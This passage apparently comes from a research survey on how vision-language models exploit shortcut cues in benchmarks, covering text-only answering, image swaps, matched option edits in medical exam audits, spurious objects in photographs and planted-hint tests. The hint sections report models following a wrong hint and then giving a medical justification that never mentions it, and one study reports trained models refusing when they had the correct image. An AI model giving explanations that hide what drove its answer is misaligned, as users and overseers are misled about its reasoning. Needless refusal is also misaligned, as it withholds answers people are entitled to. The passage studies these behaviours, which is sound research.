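| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean deleted about three quarters of each benchmark, but this can overstate how many answers the text gives away, because one lucky guess by any model is enough to delete a question. If three models guess independently on a five-option question, the probability that all of them are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. B-Clean would therefore delete about 49% of a test whose questions nobody could answer without the image. On the same assumption, the 77% that it deleted from MicroVQA would mean that text gave away about 55% of the questions.

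The lower scores are also hard to interpret. Questions that a model can answer without the image tend to be easy for it with the image, so the remaining ones are harder on average. They are also the questions where the answer each model favored from the text alone was wrong. If that preference still influences a model when it has the image, it can score below chance. This may be why GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where random guessing would score 20%. Wrong answer keys would have a similar effect, because a model that answers such questions sensibly is marked wrong with or without the image.

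GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that blind answers had distorted the original rankings. But after cleaning, the two models were only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so their new order could be due to chance.

Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of a model that wasn't used in the cleaning. A new model might be able to answer many of the remaining questions from text alone. Adding it to the group means repeating the cleaning, which changes the test for all the other models.

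In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of luck by collecting 40 answers to each of the 23,250 questions they audited from 18 common benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times from the text alone. On average, the models were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU. Ye and colleagues put chance on MMMU's multiple-choice questions at 26%, so guessing alone would earn about half of the MMMU score.

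Yuan and colleagues deleted a question if text-only answers to it averaged above 50% accuracy, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, 40.7% of the total. They attribute the text-only answers to general knowledge and to wording that makes only one option plausible.

They then deleted faulty questions and those that nearly every model could answer with the image, which left 7,262. The ranking of 27 models on this smaller set was almost the same as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order). Questions that don't need the image may therefore have little effect on a broad ranking, even though they make every model seem better at reading images than it is. The average score fell by 20.3 points, but much of that drop must come from deleting the easiest questions, so the drop doesn't measure how far text cues had inflated the scores.

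### A benchmark with low blind scores

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to write questions that give less away. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, covering tasks such as reading text, interpreting charts and judging spatial relations. For each image, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions and their answers:

- one by making the benchmark's original question harder and more dependent on the image;
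- one by combining several smaller questions about what is visible;
- one by combining the original question with smaller ones that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had written one at a time in a chat;
- one from the image alone, without any earlier text.

Gemini's instructions were to write questions that a model could answer only by examining the image, without describing its contents. Human reviewers then checked the answers and corrected any errors. All the questions share the same images, so differences in accuracy between versions must come from the questions and their answers.

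Six open models answered in free text, with and without the images. Without the images, their accuracy was 1.5% to 9.4% on the new questions and just as low on the original questions, at 5.2% to 8.7%. With the images, their accuracy on the original questions was 39.8% to 69.3%.

Blind scores were low even on the original questions, so the rewriting can't be the main reason for the result. Some of those questions come from AI2D, where the models in Yuan and colleagues' audit scored 66.7% without the diagrams. The most obvious difference is that Singla and colleagues required free-text answers, so models couldn't eliminate options or make a lucky pick from a list. The six models were also fairly small, and they did not test the commercial models without images, partly because of the cost. A stronger model might answer more of the questions from general knowledge.

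The version written from the image alone was the hardest for every model, but it did not always depend more on the image. Taking chance accuracy as zero for free-text answers, retention was between 0.10 and 0.15 on the original questions. It was higher for five of the six models on the questions written from the image alone, because these questions lowered accuracy with the image proportionally more than accuracy without it. The highest retention was 0.30, for Phi-4 Multimodal, which scored 10.0% with the image and 3.0% without. These ratios rest on only 12 to 21 correct answers per model without the image, so small differences mean little. Reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the questions written from the image alone, which suggests that writing reliable questions this way was difficult even for the model that wrote them.

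### When the image is there

Removing the image, like any partial-input test, doesn't show whether a model ignores an image it has been given. For the tall young man with chest pain, a model might infer a pneumothorax from the text when the film is missing, but when it has the film, it might reach the same answer by finding the line at the lung's edge. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of the behaviour inside models, likewise notes that output alone cannot show whether a model disregarded an image it had.

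Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, came closer to testing this by replacing the image with one from the same benchmark that was unrelated to the question. They chose this over a blank image because blanks are unlike the images models normally receive and can cause unpredictable replies. In other runs, they replaced the question, or both the question and the image.

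They did this on 23 benchmarks, using the majority answer of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correct image and question | Unrelated image | Unrelated question | Both unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| MMBench (Chinese) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |

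On AI2D, the models answered 61% of questions correctly when shown an unrelated diagram. In one example, they gave the correct number of layers in the earth when shown a diagram of a brain. They can therefore ignore an image and answer from the text. But the correct diagram raised the score by 16 points, so they did use the image on some questions.

The correct image made much more difference on POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Each image has some questions with the answer "yes" and some with the answer "no", so neither the question nor the image alone helps much in finding the answer. Goyal and colleagues had balanced their dataset similarly, by pairing each question with two images that called for different answers.

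MMBench has the opposite weakness. The models scored 70% when given the correct image with an unrelated question, because they could often choose the option that matched the image. A test that only removed the images would have made the benchmark look sound.

An average can also hide high accuracy on some types of question when the model lacks the relevant image. With an unrelated image, accuracy on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, was only slightly above chance overall, but it was 54% on questions about where one object is relative to another. Accuracy on those questions was 32% when both inputs were unrelated.

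Swapping in an unrelated image doesn't fully show whether models rely on the correct one. A model may sensibly ignore a brain diagram when the question is about the earth, but it might still examine a relevant diagram carefully. A wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, is a harder test because nothing about it looks out of place. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to refuse when the evidence was missing, then tested them with such images and with blank ones. The training eliminated made-up descriptions of blank images, but some remained for wrong images of the right kind. The models also sometimes refused to answer when they had the correct image.

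Ye and colleagues tested reliance on the image more directly with pairs of plots that differ in one fact. Both plots come with the same question but have different correct answers. For example, the question might ask for the coordinate of a named point that has moved between the two plots. A model earns credit only if it gets both right. If it ignores the images and always gives its most probable answer, it will answer both the same way and score zero.

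Before any further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 77% of 600 such pairs with the images and none without them. Gemma-3, which kept about 73% of its accuracy on ordinary free-text questions when the images were missing, also solved none of the pairs without images. A model can therefore read an image when the task requires it, even if it answers many benchmark questions without one.

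## Editing one cue at a time

Ye and colleagues changed the one fact in a plot that decided the answer, so a model that read the plot had to change its answer. A matched edit changes only a suspected cue, such as the length of an option, so a model that answers from the image should give the same answer as before.

Editing one cue can give stronger evidence that a model relies on it than a partial-input test can. Removing the image or the question changes the task, and the model may guess the hidden question or describe an image it never received, as models did in the Mirage study. After a matched edit, the model still has the question, the image and every option. If accuracy then falls by more than its ordinary variation, the edit caused the fall, though it may be unclear which effect of the edit was responsible.

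An unchanged score is harder to interpret. In the X-ray question, a model might favour long options and also detect the line at the lung's edge. If the experimenter shortens option B to "A pneumothorax", the model will still choose it, because the X-ray alone is enough to identify the answer. Matched edits measure how often a cue decides the answer, and a model can have a preference that rarely decides it.

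### An audit of medical questions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images and made matched edits to hundreds of them. The questions came from six datasets: the AMBOSS question bank, the picture quizzes of the journals JAMA and NEJM, MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM, and the health and medicine part of MMMU. The researchers looked for the cues that exam-writing rules warn about, and for others that medical images add, such as arrows, printed labels and devices. They grade the evidence for each suspected cue on a ladder:

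- a screened candidate is a cue that a program or a model has flagged;
- an ablation-supported candidate is one in a question that models can still answer with part of the input missing;
- a repair-supported candidate is one whose removal, by a matched edit, changes how models answer;
- an expert-validated candidate is one where medical experts agree that the edit weakens the cue and leaves the question sound.

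Screening, the first step, found added marks or overlays on 4,970 of 13,940 images, but their presence does not show that any model uses them.

In the second step, the researchers withheld parts of the input. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of 13 configurations of open models, and the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI.

| Input | Open models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
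| Image, question and options | 62.63 | 73.3 |
| Question and options | 53.96 | 61.6 |
| Image and options | 43.84 | 52.3 |
| Options only | 29.71 | 32.1 |

Chance accuracy is about 22%, since the number of options varies. After Ye and colleagues' correction for chance, the open models keep 79% of their above-chance accuracy without the image, and GPT-5.4 keeps 77%.

The full score can't be divided into a share for the image and a share for the text, because the gain from the image depends on which text the model also has. For the open models, adding the image raises the score by 14.1 points when they otherwise have only the options, and by 8.7 points when they also have the question. A patient's history and film often suggest the same diagnosis, so a model that has both could have used either.

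Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict answers using only the options, some facts about them such as their rank in length, and the dataset's name. It scored 38.1% overall and 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%. This result, like that of Chandak and colleagues' options-only model, shows only that the questions contain cues.

### Rewording the options

For the third step, GPT-5.4 reworded options to remove three kinds of cue. The first was length, because the correct option in each of these questions was longer than all the others. GPT-5.4 could expand one or two wrong options until at least one was five or more characters longer than the correct one. It could not change the question, the image or the correct option, or add a new diagnosis or padding such as "based on the image". It produced an acceptable edit for 306 of the 375 questions selected for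 rewriting.

The X-ray question would probably not have been among them, because option B runs to more than 100 characters and nobody can stretch "A rib fracture" that far without adding facts or padding. Most of the length cues in the audit are slight, though. The correct option was at least 30 characters and four words longer than the next longest in only 124 questions.

The second kind was spatial and prepositional wording, where only the correct option mentions a place, a source or the target of a procedure. GPT-5.4 could give a wrong option similar wording or simplify the correct one. Its instructions include short examples of both:

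| Option edited | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "chest radiograph" | "radiograph of the chest" |
| Correct | "testing from a vesicle" | "vesicle testing" |

A vesicle is a small blister, and neither edit changes what the option means. The 101 resulting pairs are loosely labelled "spatial". The researchers classify 65 of them as general preposition wording and only 12 as real spatial or anatomical relations.

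The third kind was absolute wording. A wrong option that contains "only", "never" or "all" can sound too sweeping to be true, so GPT-5.4 replaced the sweeping part with a more specific claim that was still wrong. This gave another 101 pairs.

Seventeen model configurations answered every original and edited question 20 times. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of them after each kind of edit.

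| Model | Length (306 pairs) | Spatial (101 pairs) | Absolute (101 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −6.3 | −2.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −6.4 | −8.1 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.5 | −3.8 | −4.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | −9.3 | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −10.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| Average of all 17 | −6.58 | −4.77 | −3.50 |

Every configuration lost accuracy after every kind of edit, though GPT-5.4's losses are small enough to be chance. In a separate test that showed GPT-5.4 only the options, shortening the correct one made the model choose it 3.7 points less often (95% interval 1.5 to 5.9). GPT-5.4 seems to have a mild preference for long options that rarely matters when it is also given the question and image.

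The length edit also replaces a helpful cue with a misleading one, because picking the longest option gives the right answer before the edit and a wrong answer after it. The 6.58-point drop therefore reflects both the loss of the first cue and the effect of the second. Options of equal length would probably have caused a smaller drop.

The figure also does not apply to the whole audit, because the correct option is the single longest in 21.6% of the questions. If models lost 6.58 points on those questions and nothing elsewhere, the total score would fall by 1.4 points (0.216 × 6.58). On MedThinkVQA, where the share is 38.5%, it would fall by 2.5. Effects of this size cannot explain how open models reach 54% without the image. Most of that accuracy probably comes from the case histories, which a doctor would also use.

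### Where the lost answers go

Any rewording might make a question slightly harder to read. If the length edits did only that, the models' extra errors should spread over all the wrong options. To test this, Wang and colleagues counted which wrong options the models chose.

The share of choices going to the wrong options GPT-5.4 had lengthened rose by 9.47 points, while the share going to the wrong options it had left alone fell by 2.87. The difference, 6.60 points, nearly equals the loss in accuracy. Choices therefore shifted to the lengthened options from both the correct answer and the other wrong ones, which a general increase in difficulty would not produce. After the absolute-wording edits, the reworded options gained 4.07 points and the other wrong options lost 1.46.

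The result for spatial wording is weaker. Only 46 of the 101 pairs were suitable for this count, because the edits in the other 55 changed more than the targeted wrong options. In the 46, the edited options gained 2.63 points and the untouched wrong options lost 0.69. The correct option therefore lost about 1.9 points, much less than the 4.77 points it lost in the full set. Some of the larger loss may come from rewording correct options, which can make them harder to recognise, or from differences between the two groups of questions.

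Adding a phrase such as "of the chest" also makes an option longer, and in seven of the 46 pairs the edited option became the longest. Without those seven pairs, the edited options still gained 2.70 points relative to the untouched ones (interval 0.49 to 4.99), so the added spatial wording itself seems to attract some choices.

### Length or plausibility

An edit that makes a wrong option less conspicuous may also make it more convincing, and counting which options the model switches to does not separate the two effects. For example, changing "An enlarged heart" in the X-ray question to "Enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" makes the option longer but also makes it sound more like a radiologist's report. A model unaffected by length might choose it more often, and the count would look the same.

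This matters most for absolute wording. Replacing "all of the above" with a specific wrong claim gives the model a new and perhaps more convincing wrong option. The 3.50-point drop may come as much from that new option as from a tendency to reject options with words like "all".

Wang and colleagues tested the length cue in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, shortened the correct options and left the wrong ones unchanged. The models were then given only the options, and they chose the correct one 6.79 points less often. In the 71 pairs where the correct option was no longer the single longest, they chose the longest wrong option 4.82 points more often, although its wording was the same. In 21 pairs where the shortening step had left the text identical, the rate of choosing the correct option barely changed (−0.27 points).

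Shortening can remove detail, so this result might have occurred because the correct option became less convincing. It can't be explained by a more convincing wrong option. In 235 of the 306 pairs, the correct option was still the longest after the cut. The other 71 would have needed a drop of about 29 points to produce the average by themselves, which seems unlikely given the gain of under 5 points for the longest wrong option. Either the models respond to smaller differences in length, or the missing detail made the correct option less attractive.

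Expert reviewers examined 150 of the option edits and judged 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other 8. They found the cue fully reduced in 91 and partly in 57. This doesn't settle the matter, because an edited option can be medically wrong, as it should be, and still be more tempting than before. A better control would reword the same wrong options without making them longer. If the models then chose them no more often, length would be the likely cause. The present evidence for length is good, and stronger than the evidence for absolute wording.

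### Marks on images and details about patients

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to images, looking for arrows, circles and highlights that pointed at the relevant finding when the question did not need them. An image-editing model erased the marks and filled in the tissue beneath, and 200 pairs passed the quality checks. In another 302 questions, GPT-5.4 removed or generalised patient details, such as ethnicity, occupation or housing, that it classified as unnecessary for the answer.

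GPT-5.4 also judged whether the models' explanations for the original questions used the detail in question. The table gives the share that did and the change in accuracy for each model family.

| Family | Explanations using the mark (%) | Change without it (points) | Explanations using the patient detail (%) | Change without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7 | −1.82 | 47.4 | −1.29 |
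| Qwen3-VL | 36.6 | −0.83 | 60.5 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 41.4 | +0.23 | 73.5 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | −1.18 | 17.5 | −0.02 |

The average loss across all configurations was about 1.1 points for the marks and 0.4 for the patient details. Removing the marks lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by 3.75 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 3.55, but the full GPT-5.4's by only 0.05.

MedGemma's explanations mentioned patient details far more often than those of the GPT-5.4 family, but removing the details caused little or no loss of accuracy in either family. An explanation that mentions a cue is therefore poor evidence that the answer depended on it.

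The researchers also report how often a model that used the cue switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the edit. For image marks, this happened in 14.3% of cue uses for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.7% for MedGemma-27B. They treat it as a stricter measure of harmful reliance, but it leaves out changes from wrong to right. For GPT-5.4 the rate was 5.6%, yet the model's accuracy hardly moved, so about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right. A model whose answers vary from run to run will produce such changes without any edit.

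Chest drains and other treatment devices were a minor problem in these exams, unlike in the X-ray collections that hospitals supply for training. Among 1,347 suspected cases, the audit found 9 confirmed shortcuts and 48 borderline ones. Removing a drain from an image can damage the medical content, so Wang and colleagues recommend dropping such questions instead of editing them.

### A text-only score below chance

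The audit ends with a new 1,000-question test, also called MedQA-MM. The researchers selected the questions from the 4,432 in MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the medical part of MMMU. They scored the questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, and removed or repaired those with shortcuts. On the new test, models score 5.21% from the text alone, 12.33% from the options alone, 28.47% from the image and options, and 26.59% from all three.

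Chance on these questions is between 20% and 26%. Removing every useful cue from the text should lower a text-only score to chance, but the score here fell to a quarter of that. Selection is the obvious cause, and it may also explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance after B-Clean.

Suppose a model gets no useful information from the text of some five-option questions, and the experimenter keeps only the questions it got wrong. On a second attempt, the model repeats its earlier answer three quarters of the time and otherwise guesses at random. It will score 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, on average, even though nobody has edited the questions. A low score on repaired questions therefore can't show how much the repairs achieved.

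The text may also mislead models in general. If the history strongly suggests one disease but the film shows another, most models that can't see the film will answer wrongly, so a filter that selects questions that depend on the image will tend to keep such cases. This would help explain why models did slightly better without the question than with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 300 wrong answers and found that the question text had contributed to the error in 32. Experts agreed with 92% of its judgements on a subset of 100.

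Testing models that took no part in the filtering could help distinguish between these explanations. If they score close to chance from the text, the filter mostly captured errors specific to the models used for filtering. If they also score about 5%, the text misleads models more widely. They might even score well, as GPT-5.6 did on the Ukrainian exam questions that remained after filtering with Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and colleagues claim only that the test has fewer shortcuts under the checks they ran.

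Selecting hard questions can also select faulty ones, a problem B-Clean shares. In a separate set of 70 errors on the new test, the expert panel attributed 29 to faults in the question or its data, more than to any other cause, and 15 to failures of visual understanding. The sample is small and may not represent the whole test, but a low score on the test reflects more than how badly models read medical images.

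### Misleading objects in photographs

Outside medicine, a cue is often another object in the picture. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) introduced a test of 2,400 questions about photographs and drawings in which the surroundings suggest the wrong answer. In one, a person holds a boot over a bathroom sink, and the task is to identify the item next to the hygiene products. The right option is "A footwear object", but a model chose "A container for liquids", which fits a bathroom better.

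To find such images, the researchers ran CLIP, a model that matches pictures with labels, and kept images where it ranked the true label somewhat too low. For the main source of images, that meant sixth to tenth place. GPT-4 then listed features of the true object and of the objects CLIP had ranked higher. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, used these lists to sort each image into one or two of nine kinds of cue, including background, accompanying objects, colour and viewing angle. It also wrote a four-option question about each image.

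GPT-4V had the highest accuracy at 80.9%, followed by GPT-4o at 78.0% and Claude 3 Opus at 77.2%. Smaller open models did far worse, with a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-v1.5 getting 33.7%. GPT-4V did better on questions about accompanying objects (85.3%) than on those about relative size (67.6%). These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are of little use for judging current ones.

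One problem with the ranking is that GPT-4V took a test it had written. Another is that many open models of the time used CLIP to process images, so a test built from CLIP's mistakes put them at a disadvantage. More importantly, the test has no version of each picture without the misleading surroundings. If a model misses the boot, we can't tell whether the bathroom misled it or the boot is hard to make out.

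Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, supply the missing comparison, though with different photographs instead of edited ones. For a target such as a fire hydrant, their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with hydrants, such as a road, and filters out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the hydrant itself.
2. An object detector scores every photograph for each of these things.
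3. The model under test looks at the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and as many with the lowest, and answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?"
4. The researchers compare its answers for the two groups, and keep the object that makes the greatest difference.

Photographs that contain the target are used to measure recognition, and photographs without it are used to measure false detections. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in other settings.

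The table gives the averages over the object categories in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, in per cent.

| Model | Recognised, cue present | Recognised, cue absent | False detections, cue present | False detections, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
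| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

The first four models date from 2024, and Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, is small, so none of these results describe the strongest current systems. Qwen3.5-9B still shows the effect. On 100 categories from ImageNet, another large photo collection, its recognition fell from 97.0% to 83.3% without the cue, and its false detections rose from 1.9% to 18.8% with it. The paper's text gives an increase in false detections on ImageNet of at least 18 times for every model, but the figures for Qwen3.5-9B show an increase of about ten times.

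Hosseini and colleagues warn against using these results to compare models directly, because their method is meant to find strong cues and may miss the strongest one for a given model and dataset. Picking the largest of many differences also exaggerates its size, although a comparison with random groupings indicates that the effects are not just chance. The two groups of photographs may also differ in other ways. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller, darker or half hidden, and a model could miss it for that reason.

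A further experiment avoids this last problem by removing the target from its own photograph. Models divide an image into patches, and the researchers deleted the patches that contained the object before the model processed them. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of images where the cue was present and 15.1% where it was absent. On completely black images, the rate was 5.5%. The deleted patches leave gaps unlike anything in the models' training, and the outline of a gap may hint at what is missing. This could explain the high rates overall, but it less clearly explains an error rate more than twice as high when the cue is present.

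Better prompts did not solve the problem in the three older open models the researchers tested. Telling LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its recognition of objects without the cue from 85.2% to 91.2%, but its false detections with the cue rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking it to describe the image first cut false detections to 5.6% but also cut recognition to 72.0%. Both prompts mainly changed how readily LLaVA answered "yes". Even when the prompt named the strongest cue the researchers had found, a clear gap remained between pictures with and without it.

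## Planted hints and what the explanation admits

A matched edit removes a cue that a question already contains. Researchers can also add a cue, such as the line "I think the answer is C" above the X-ray question, whose correct answer is B. Because they planted the cue, they know that a faithful trace should mention it if the model switches to C.

The experiment produces two rates. The switch rate is the share of answers not already on the hinted option that move to it. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these switches where the hint appears in the trace as a reason for the answer.

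Suppose a model answers 100 questions without a hint, and 10 of its answers already match the option the hint will name. With the hint, 45 of the other 90 answers change to that option, so the switch rate is 50%. If 9 of the traces for those 45 answers attribute the answer to the hint and the other 36 give some other reason, the acknowledgement rate is 20%.

A few of those 36 switches may have happened without the hint, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. If 3 of the 90 answers would have moved to the same option on a second run without the hint, the hint still caused about 33 or more of the silent switches. Dividing the 9 acknowledgements by all 100 questions would be a mistake, because there is no influence to acknowledge when the hint did not affect the answer.

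### From "always A" to "always B"

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They reordered the options in the prompt's solved examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models' answers to new questions shifted towards A, but their traces gave other reasons for those answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints in prompts for reasoning models and found that these models also often used a hint without mentioning it.

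Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the "always A" test on newer text models and added two easier cues: an asterisk beside the correct answer in each example, and a theme running through the correct answers, such as a preference for Asian over American references. Reasoning models were about as susceptible to the cues as other models. They mentioned the themes and asterisks somewhat more often, but neither group often mentioned that the answer was always first.

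The cue had little visible effect in a later medical study. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 text-only questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Each question followed three solved examples whose correct answers were all at B. When the correct answer was not B, the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. The net shift of answers towards B was zero for all three models, and no explanation mentioned position.

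With no switches, an acknowledgement rate of zero doesn't measure faithfulness. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may resist the cue better or that MedQA may be too easy for the cue to matter. Three examples may also be too few to establish a pattern.

The pattern may even have steered Gemini away from B. After the three examples, it answered 80% of the questions correctly when the right answer was at B and 97% when it was elsewhere, a difference unlikely to be chance. Counting shifts towards B cannot detect this, so the study may have missed an unacknowledged influence, though a technical fault, such as unreadable replies in one run, could also explain the difference.

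### A hint that states the answer

Afolabi and colleagues then gave the same models the same questions with a much blunter cue, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." The table shows the results, in per cent, when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Answers matching the hint | Explanations mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
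| GPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

All three models usually switched from a correct answer to the hinted one. Switching can be reasonable, because the hint could have come from someone who knows the answer. But GPT-5 and Gemini then presented a medical argument for the wrong option without mentioning the hint, which is a more serious problem for a reader.

The zeros may understate how often these models mention the hint. The prompt asked for an explanation of only two to four sentences, and mentions of the hint were identified by keyword search. Gemini may have mentioned it in its full reasoning trace, which its provider does not release.

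Claude's explanations mentioned the hint only when the hint was wrong. When it was right, Claude chose the hinted option all 100 times, including on 11 questions it had previously answered differently. How often a model mentions wrong hints can therefore overstate how often it mentions hints that lead it to the right answer.

### Cues in the text and in the image

Balasubramanian and colleagues designed image versions of the usual text cues. They used 100 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual perception. Each question asks which of two objects, marked by coloured boxes, is closer to the camera.

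| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hint | "According to me, answer is (A)" | A hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | A mirrored picture, which swaps left and right |

Each question appeared in two versions, one with the cue favouring the correct answer and one with it favouring a wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures the effect of the cue. The researchers analysed the traces only for cues with a statistically significant effect. They calculated the acknowledgement rate from questions that a model got right when the cue helped and wrong when it misled. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each trace relied on the cue, mentioned it without relying on it, or didn't mention it.

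The four models trained with reinforcement learning (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) had a far higher rate of acknowledging cues than the rest, and the cues affected them less. The rate was practically zero for instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests without special training in long reasoning. It was also practically zero for the two models that the paper classes as having learned to reason by imitating written examples.

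This comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Three of the four models in the reinforcement-learning group are commercial systems, which may be more capable in other ways. VLM-R1 is one of the two supposed imitators, but its developers describe it as "R1-style", after a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. If it belongs in that group instead, reinforcement learning alone is not enough to make a model acknowledge cues.

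Even the models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged some cues more often than others: stated hints more often than markings, and text cues more often than the corresponding image cues. They almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. Showing them solved examples in which the cue always pointed to the correct answer did not make them mention it more often. Like Claude, they acknowledged a cue more often when it pointed to the wrong answer.

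Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when it seems a reasonable basis for an answer. A person can sensibly give "the hint says A" as a reason, but not "the box around A is thicker". They acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the pattern.

### Cues that nobody planted

The researchers used two existing photo collections to test cues that occur in the pictures themselves. In one, Waterbirds, the model must classify a bird as a water bird or a land bird, and the background sometimes suggests the wrong answer. The table gives results for six of the twelve models, in per cent.

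| Model | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, misleading background | Traces crediting the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97 | 49 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98 | 75 | 88 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95 | 36 | 94 |
| QVQ-72B | 96 | 62 | 88 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 85 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 90 | 70 |

The large difference between training methods disappears for background cues. Llama and Qwen are instruction-tuned, and LLaVA-CoT learned from written examples, but two of these three cited the background at least as often as the models trained with reinforcement learning. A model that never mentions a thick box may readily mention a lake in the background.

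The second collection, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. Most blond people in it are women, so gender is a possible spurious cue. Many traces mentioned gender, but no model gave it as a reason for its answer in more than 1% of its traces. For most models, accuracy was 2 to 10 points lower on blond men and non-blond women than on the other photographs. Gender therefore probably determined few of the answers, and some of the traces that don't give it as a reason may be accurate.

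### Misleading captions

Captions are a more realistic cue, since people often describe a picture when they ask about it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) put false captions before questions about counting and spatial relations. For example, a question about the number of chairs might follow "This is an image with five chairs" when five is one of the wrong options. In a second test, they wrote a similar false statement at the start of the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue.

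The tests covered five open reasoning models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. False captions and false openings both substantially lowered accuracy. The caption "This is an image" had almost no effect, and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the models were responding to what the caption said and not merely to extra text.

Adding "But I could be wrong" to a false caption restored some of the lost accuracy, while adding a similar doubt to a correct caption made that caption less helpful. The models thus gave a caption less weight when it expressed doubt, whether or not it matched the image. Offering "I'm not sure" as an extra answer option did not help much. On average, models chose it for at most 10% of questions with false captions, and their accuracy fell slightly.

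Zhao and colleagues ran a related test in which the model had to draw a box around an object that fitted a description. The false text said that the object was on the opposite side of the picture. They measured how well the model's box overlapped with the correct one, and the table shows the percentage of that overlap that was lost.

| Model | False caption | False opening to the trace |
|---|---|---|
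| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6 | 22 |
| Vision-R1 | 13 | 11 |
| SpaceR | 39 | 80 |
| Video-R1 | 52 | 19 |

The last four models all come from the first, and the false caption hurt the results of three of them more than it hurt the first model's. Since they differ so much, reinforcement learning in general is unlikely to be the cause. The particular training data and rewards probably matter more. Video-R1 was also much worse at the task to begin with.

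### Confidence after a false statement

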